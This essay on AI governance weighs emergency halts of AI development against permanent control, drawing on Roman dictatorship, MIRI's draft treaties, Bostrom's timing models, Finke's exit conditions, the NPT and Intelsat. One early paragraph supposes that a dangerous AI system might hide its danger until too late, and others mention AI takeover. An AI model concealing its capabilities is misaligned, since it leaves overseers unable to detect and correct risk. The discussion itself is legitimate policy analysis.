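The pace of AI progress lends considerable support to the claim of imminence. If the length of programming tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. If AI can do one day's work in late 2026, it would then be able to do about three months' work by late 2028. Someone who described powerful AI in 2020 as a problem for the distant future would have to revise that view.

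But this is evidence only that AI will soon be far more capable. For a catastrophe to happen, the systems would also have to pursue harmful goals, or obey people who did, and overcome whatever defenses existed by then. Experts disagree sharply about this risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the methods behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun has dismissed fears of an AI takeover as ridiculous. Whether catastrophe seems possible soon therefore depends on who is judging, even among well-informed people.

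A danger can also be serious without being imminent. If a house has a 2 percent chance of burning down each year, the chance over ten years is 18 percent, and the owner should install sprinklers, but breaking down the walls makes sense only once there is smoke. Advocates can answer that AI might give no such warning, because a system clever enough to be dangerous might hide the danger until it was too late. If so, people who waited for catastrophe to seem imminent would never act in time. This reply has some force, but it requires a broader exception than the one Scott wrote, and almost anyone who feared a hidden danger could claim that broader exception.

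Whether the decision must be quick depends partly on what people are deciding. At the present pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow eightfold during a year of negotiations, so waiting for a perfect treaty could be reckless. A government can act much sooner on companies under its jurisdiction, as the United States did with its June order against Anthropic. Because the leading developers still need large data centers, a fast, temporary halt is more practical than it would be if anyone could train the best models at home.

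Governments can also act quickly by agreement. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty in less than two weeks, although they had years of failed talks to draw on. The case suggests that governments should prepare for an AI emergency before they are sure one is coming. It gives little support to the idea that only a single team acting in secret could be fast enough.

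When people have to decide before they can check whether an alarm is false, they have more reason than usual to choose something they can reverse. The US government based its June order on disputed facts, but it could at least lift the order later.

### Why haste does not require permanence

Even if catastrophe is imminent and only a quick decision can avert it, it doesn't follow that the decision must be permanent. An emergency can justify acting without people's consent without also justifying permanent control over them.

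The Roman Republic built this distinction into its constitution. In a crisis, one of the two consuls, usually on the Senate's advice, named a dictator, who could command the army and act with few of the usual restraints. The dictator was appointed for a particular task and held office for at most six months. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, rescued a trapped Roman army and resigned on the sixteenth day. The details may be legend, but the Romans appointed dictators dozens of times over three centuries, and none of them overthrew the republic.

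The Roman dictatorship gave one man great power for a fixed term, and normally someone else had declared the emergency. It broke down when those conditions disappeared. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, after his army had won a civil war. He later gave up the office, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar, who also had a loyal army, became dictator for life.

Temporary powers therefore end reliably only if someone other than their holder decides whether to extend them and can enforce the decision. An expiry date is not enough if the holder can extend it. The German Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years, but the regime kept extending it until Nazi rule ended. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed one concerning Iran for more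 than forty years.

For AI, this favors emergency measures that leave other people with independent power. If governments closed the largest data centers for six months, the owners, courts and voters could still demand that the centers reopen. A team whose AI had overpowered every rival might sincerely promise to step down after six months, but nobody could make the team keep its promise. Nobody could make a singleton keep such a promise either.

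Advocates can defend permanence on the separate ground that people can't forget how to build AI, so the danger will outlast any emergency. This is a serious argument, but a lasting danger leaves people time to debate how to live with it. The more AI resembles a fire rather than a permanent hazard, the stronger the case for acting at once and the weaker the case for a permanent settlement.

They might reply that both are true, because the chance to impose permanent control will disappear as more organizations become able to train leading models. That is a reason to act while there are few of them. But a temporary halt could also slow the spread of chips and methods, which would keep the chance open while people considered what should come next. The advocates would have to show that even a renewable halt would fail. Their best evidence might be that members tire of restrictions. Any AI treaty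 with an expiry date faces that problem, but its designers can try to solve it.

### When planners meet the least resistance

Scott's note permits more drastic action in an emergency, but his history suggests that emergencies are the worst time for it. He writes that high-modernist planners faced the least opposition during war, revolution, economic collapse or newly won independence, when other ways of coordinating people "had failed or seemed utterly inadequate". Such conditions encourage leaders to seize emergency powers and bring to prominence elites who reject the past and have revolutionary plans for everyone else.

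The two passages are compatible, because an emergency can make a quick decision necessary and also weaken the people who would normally notice that the decision was wrong. Both passages also describe how a situation appears, since the catastrophe "seems" imminent in one and ordinary institutions "seemed" inadequate in the other. A planner with a grand design has good reason to encourage both impressions, and may sincerely believe them.

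Scott finds the planners' haste understandable. Revolutionaries had good reason to hate the order they overthrew, and some had reason to suspect that immediate democracy would bring it back. He says leaders of newly independent countries could not be faulted for "wasting no time". But he adds that understanding their reasons is no excuse for overlooking the enormous damage they did. Someone who fears extinction has an even better reason to hurry, but that doesn't make their plan any more likely to be right.

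An AI emergency could produce the same mixture of real danger and weak opposition. After a disaster that killed thousands of people, a frightened public might accept within a week an arrangement that it would have rejected after a year of debate. Scott's exception would apply most clearly to measures that stopped the immediate danger. It would be much harder to apply to an arrangement that also settled who would control AI a century later, because the people best able to object would be weakest when that decision was made.

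## AI agreements with an exit built in

A government that halts AI development in an emergency will eventually have to decide whether and how to restart it. The most detailed plans for a worldwide halt leave that decision for later. A few writers have begun to work out how a halt could end, and there is some experience to draw on from older treaties.

### What two draft treaties say about their own end

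The agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed in November 2025 would let people keep using existing AI but would allow little work to make it more capable. It would limit training to 10²⁴ operations for a new model and 10²³ for further training of an existing one. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had by 2025 trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the limit for new models. Owners of large chip clusters would have to move them to monitored facilities, where American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any medium-sized training run.

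If somebody tried to build superintelligence anyway, member states would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, they could sabotage the computers, seize the chips or bomb the data center, even in a country that had never signed the agreement.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has similar limits and the same means of enforcement. It puts a council of fifteen states in charge, among them the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority could raise the limits on computation. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could block any increase.

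Neither draft has an end date. A member may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, wording used in arms treaties since the Cold War. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack it to enforce the ban.

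Scher and colleagues do not want the ban to last forever. In their commentary, they suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment (the effort to give AI the right goals) and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. They expect this could take decades. They write that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough.

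None of these conditions appears in the articles that states would sign. The articles require a government that bombs a data center to announce what would make it stop, and to stop when that happens, but they don't require members to say what would end the ban itself.

The annotated draft gives a practical reason for the omission. Governments might agree to stop a race well before they agree on how to resume development, so negotiating both at once could prevent a treaty. This is sensible advice for getting signatures, but it means the restrictions continue whenever the members disagree. If China thought the conditions were satisfied and the United States did not, the ban would remain in force, even if the United States really wanted to keep a commercial advantage.

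### What a long delay costs

Bostrom (2026) notes the same gap in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay.

His main argument is that delay would lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with the right goals might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

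In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, people of any age would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, and would live another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

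This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The answer changes a great deal if people can also wait. Suppose building it now carries a 20 percent risk and further research would cut the risk to 5 percent. With Bostrom's figures and a constant death rate of one in 40 per year, waiting is worthwhile only if the research takes less than about seven years. After that, the average person loses more from the chance of dying before the launch than they gain from a safer one. In Bostrom's own models, the best wait is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

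He would often prefer to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. Yudkowsky would reply that a system powerful enough to teach them what they need might also be powerful enough to kill them during the pause.

The calculation counts only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this, and cites his earlier work showing that a very long delay can be right if future generations count too and the delay makes extinction less likely. He also says that his models do not by themselves imply any policy. They still show that a ban does harm every year it lasts, so its designers need a way to notice when the harm outweighs the benefit.

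A fixed date is a crude way to build an exit into an agreement. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his models, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, but they still improve the outcome. They would help only if the people in charge were willing to act on the results.

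### Conditions for lifting the limits

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looks for such conditions in existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a single country that wants to leave early.

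Finke assumes that members of an AI agreement would limit the computation in each training run and later raise the limit gradually. He wants a condition for raising it to have four properties. It should be accurate, meaning that members meet it only when the danger has really diminished. Members should be able to verify it. It should leave each country enough sovereignty that the country would rather stay in the agreement than cheat. Ideally, something similar should have worked before. He considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, and rates several possible conditions.

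| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events, as judged by one country | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

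Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing an agreement, but nobody yet knows how to define enough of it. A council of experts could decide, though governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled. If the test were precise, companies would be tempted to satisfy its wording without making their systems safe. Opponents of AI could also cheat, for example by causing an accident if relaxation depended on a period without any.

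Finke's solution borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed on what to restrict. Two years later they adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion, Finke proposes the reverse order, in which governments would impose the limits first and work out afterwards how to lift them.

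Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members had not agreed on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Members would therefore have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

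The main difference from the MIRI agreement is what happens in a deadlock. A government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposed condition, vote against the extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. Under the MIRI agreement, a government that wanted to keep the ban could do so just by refusing any change. As a compromise, the limit could rise slowly by default, perhaps tenfold every two years, unless a majority voted to hold it. Neither side could then get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate.

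### Two agreements that postponed the final decision

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide its future 25 years later. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes this timetable as a compromise among the negotiators. When members met in New York in 1995, they could extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not simply end it.

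Some countries without nuclear weapons wanted a 25-year extension, because the prospect of another vote would put pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. But during the general debate, about 80 countries supported indefinite extension and ten opposed it, according to Rauf and Johnson (1995). A majority vote would have been enough, but members wanted consensus on such an important decision. They reached it by combining indefinite extension with a stronger review process and a set of principles for disarmament.

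People still disagree about whether this was a good bargain. In a 2025 interview with the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, one expert said a single fixed term would have been "a death sentence for the treaty", since it would have expired after 10 or 25 years. Du Preez, in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, wrote 26 years after the conference that divisions among the members were at least as wide as when the promises were made. The nuclear powers still have their weapons, and the other members can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

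The NPT is encouraging for AI in one respect, because its members had lived under it for a generation before they made it permanent and so knew much more about it than its founders did. But the countries that benefited most from the treaty gave up little to secure its extension. If the members of an AI agreement plan to vote on its future, those with the least power should get what they were promised before the vote.

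Intelsat's founders also put off the final decision, and in their case the leading member, the United States, lost power as a result. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States secured a quick deal in 1964 by agreeing to renegotiate later. Under the interim terms, the United States had about 60 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. An American company, COMSAT, ran the system.

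Talks on a definitive agreement began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 percent, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat over several years, and included a procedure for countries to set up separate satellite systems. The United States went through with the renegotiation even though it had expected to lose influence.

It had good reason to, because a global satellite network is of little use unless other countries cooperate and host ground stations. But a country that controlled AGI might not need its partners for much longer. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first AGI project could grow into a de facto world government, so they want it to start under an explicitly interim, time-limited arrangement, before anyone knows how much power it will have.

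The treaty in Forethought's plan for an AGI project sets a deadline for a definitive arrangement of five years after AGI is developed or 2045, whichever comes first. Every founding member would have a switch that could shut down the project's data centers. If technically possible, the members would also encrypt the model and divide it among themselves, so that nobody could run it without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards would replace the dependence on partners that kept the United States negotiating in 1969.

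A deadline five years after AGI looks too late. Intelsat's members needed four years to negotiate and ratify their definitive terms, and satellite technology changed slowly compared with AI. By then, one member might have found a way around the switches and lost interest in negotiating. The founders would be in a stronger position if they settled the definitive terms before AGI arrived, or at least agreed on what would happen if the talks failed.

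### Viatopia and the long reflection

An interim agreement is easier to design if its members know what they are waiting for. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests an answer in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help.

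MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier promoted a more specific version, the long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then spends a long time debating what kind of future would be best. MacAskill now treats it as one possible viatopia. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, ways for better arguments to win over time, and a wide range of futures that remain possible.

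He contrasts this approach with utopian planning, which starts from an ideal society and tries to build it. Every generation has had people who were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found them obviously wrong, a view Scott would largely share.

MacAskill also rejects the purely piecemeal planning that Popper recommended. He argues that many huge problems will arrive at once during a transition to superintelligence, and people will need a way to rank them. Someone who deals only with the most urgent problem cannot tell whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and may choose quick benefits over the distant future.

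This is a fair criticism of planning without any direction, but it does not refute Scott's first rule. The Japanese engineer who built one small dam at a time knew that the aim was to stop erosion. A government could likewise take small steps toward a viatopia, using that aim to decide which step to try next.

The harder problem is that MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep many futures possible, but also to be stable enough that its structures "cannot be easily overturned". He has reason to want both, since a society that protected open debate but let any faction abolish it would not keep its options open for long. Yet whoever protects these structures needs the power to defeat people who want to change them, and some of those people may be right.

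Constitutions manage this tension by making some changes slow instead of impossible. A viatopia could let people replace any of its institutions, including the ones that protect debate, if large majorities agreed in two votes several years apart. This rule would stop a sudden seizure of power while still letting people change their minds after careful thought. The rule would not help if the founders had misjudged which structures were worth protecting and an AI enforced them so strictly that no vote could take effect.

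The long reflection also has no obvious end. Philosophers have debated the good life for more than two thousand years without agreeing. If people had to agree before anyone could make an irreversible choice, the waiting period could become the permanent settlement. As with a ban on AI, somebody would have to say in advance what would be enough to end it.

### How temporary arrangements go wrong

Temporary measures often outlive their purpose. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for its war with France and abolished it after the war. In 1842 the government brought it back for a planned three years. The tax still expires every April unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament has renewed it for well over a century because the state now depends on the money. Governments could come to depend in the same way on an AI inspection agency that told them what their rivals were doing. Bostrom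 warns that a brief AI moratorium could become a permanent ban, and that the machinery for enforcing it could push society toward totalitarianism.

The income tax also shows that annual renewal has some value. To keep the tax, the government has to win a vote each year in a parliament that could refuse. A renewable AI agreement would be similarly safe as long as its members could manage without the agency and had the means to shut it down.

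The opposite failure is an agreement that lapses too soon. Suppose limits on AI need to last 25 years, and members renew them every two years after an initial five-year term. Members would have to renew the limits ten times in a row. If each renewal had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeeded would be only about 60 percent. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed a single extension of no more than five years. The two countries used it, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, and the treaty has now expired.

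Giving a treaty unlimited duration does not solve this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union set no end date for their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. The NPT, which is older and originally had a fixed term, is still in force. Two cases prove very little, but they do not support the idea that a treaty must be formally permanent to last.

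When limits on AI end, the race could resume with better chips and algorithms. Suppose that chips of a given price double in power every two years and that better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year. After a five-year halt, a company could train a system that would have required almost 1,400 times as much computation as the same budget could have bought at the start. If a ban on research had stopped all progress in algorithms, the increase would be less than sixfold. Advocates of an exit therefore face a trade-off, because a research ban makes the exit safer but also erodes the skills that Scott's fourth rule would protect.

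Raising the limit on computation in stages reduces the problem without banning research completely. Members could allow ten times more, test the resulting systems for a year, and go further only if nothing alarming had happened. Companies would still have better chips and algorithms, but could not use them all immediately.

A known end date also changes what people do before it arrives. Finke expects developers who are confident the agreement will lapse to spend its final years preparing to expand. They could order chips, reserve electricity and hire staff without training an illegal model, and then lobby governments not to renew. If the limits ended only when members met a safety condition, the same companies would have a reason to pay for safety research. They would also have a reason to press for an easy test, so the people who write the test should not depend on them for money or jobs.

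### A time-limited agreement under the four rules

The fairest version to test would combine the better features of these proposals. It would limit training for five years, let members extend the limits by a vote, and raise them in stages as developers met published safety conditions. Governments would keep their own courts, armies and inspectors. While the agreement lasted, it could stop a reckless developer as effectively as a permanent ban. Advocates of a permanent ban would give up only the promise of permanence, which no treaty has been able to guarantee.

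The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues follows Scott's rule of taking small steps better in how it ends than in how it begins. They describe a gradual path to it, in which the United States and China first exchange information, then give notice of large training runs, and then test inspection methods together. But a worldwide halt is still a large step, even if a five-year term limits the damage from a mistake. The halt's effects would also be hard to interpret, because no country would be left unrestricted for comparison.

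The agreement does best on reversibility, provided the members keep their chips. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the world's AI chips and chip factories, which might force a cheating country to spend a decade or more rebuilding them. They chose instead to keep the chips under guard so that people could still use existing AI. That choice leaves less time to catch a cheating country, but members could resume development without first rebuilding an industry. The rule that a departing country must surrender its chips is much harder to reconcile with Scott's advice, because a government that concluded the ban was a mistake could not act on that conclusion. A better rule would let the country keep its chips under international inspection.

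A time-limited agreement also leaves more room for surprises than a permanent one, since its members would have to look at the evidence again when it expired. Like the American group that planned in 1946 for only a decade or two of atomic control, they would admit from the start that their knowledge would go out of date. The weakness of a fixed end date is that dangerous progress could come a month after the limits lapsed, so the members would need a way to restore them quickly. They could keep the inspectors and the register of chips for some years after the limits ended, which would be far less of a burden than continuing the ban.

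How well an agreement follows Scott's rule on human inventiveness depends on who writes the exit conditions. Finke's plan gives the task to people who would have seen the restrictions in operation, as the rule recommends. They would do it better if researchers, companies and governments outside the leading countries could propose conditions and see why any were rejected. The agreement's short term also helps, because an engineer who last trained a large model five years ago can probably catch up within months, but after a thirty-year ban, most of the people who knew how to do it would have retired.
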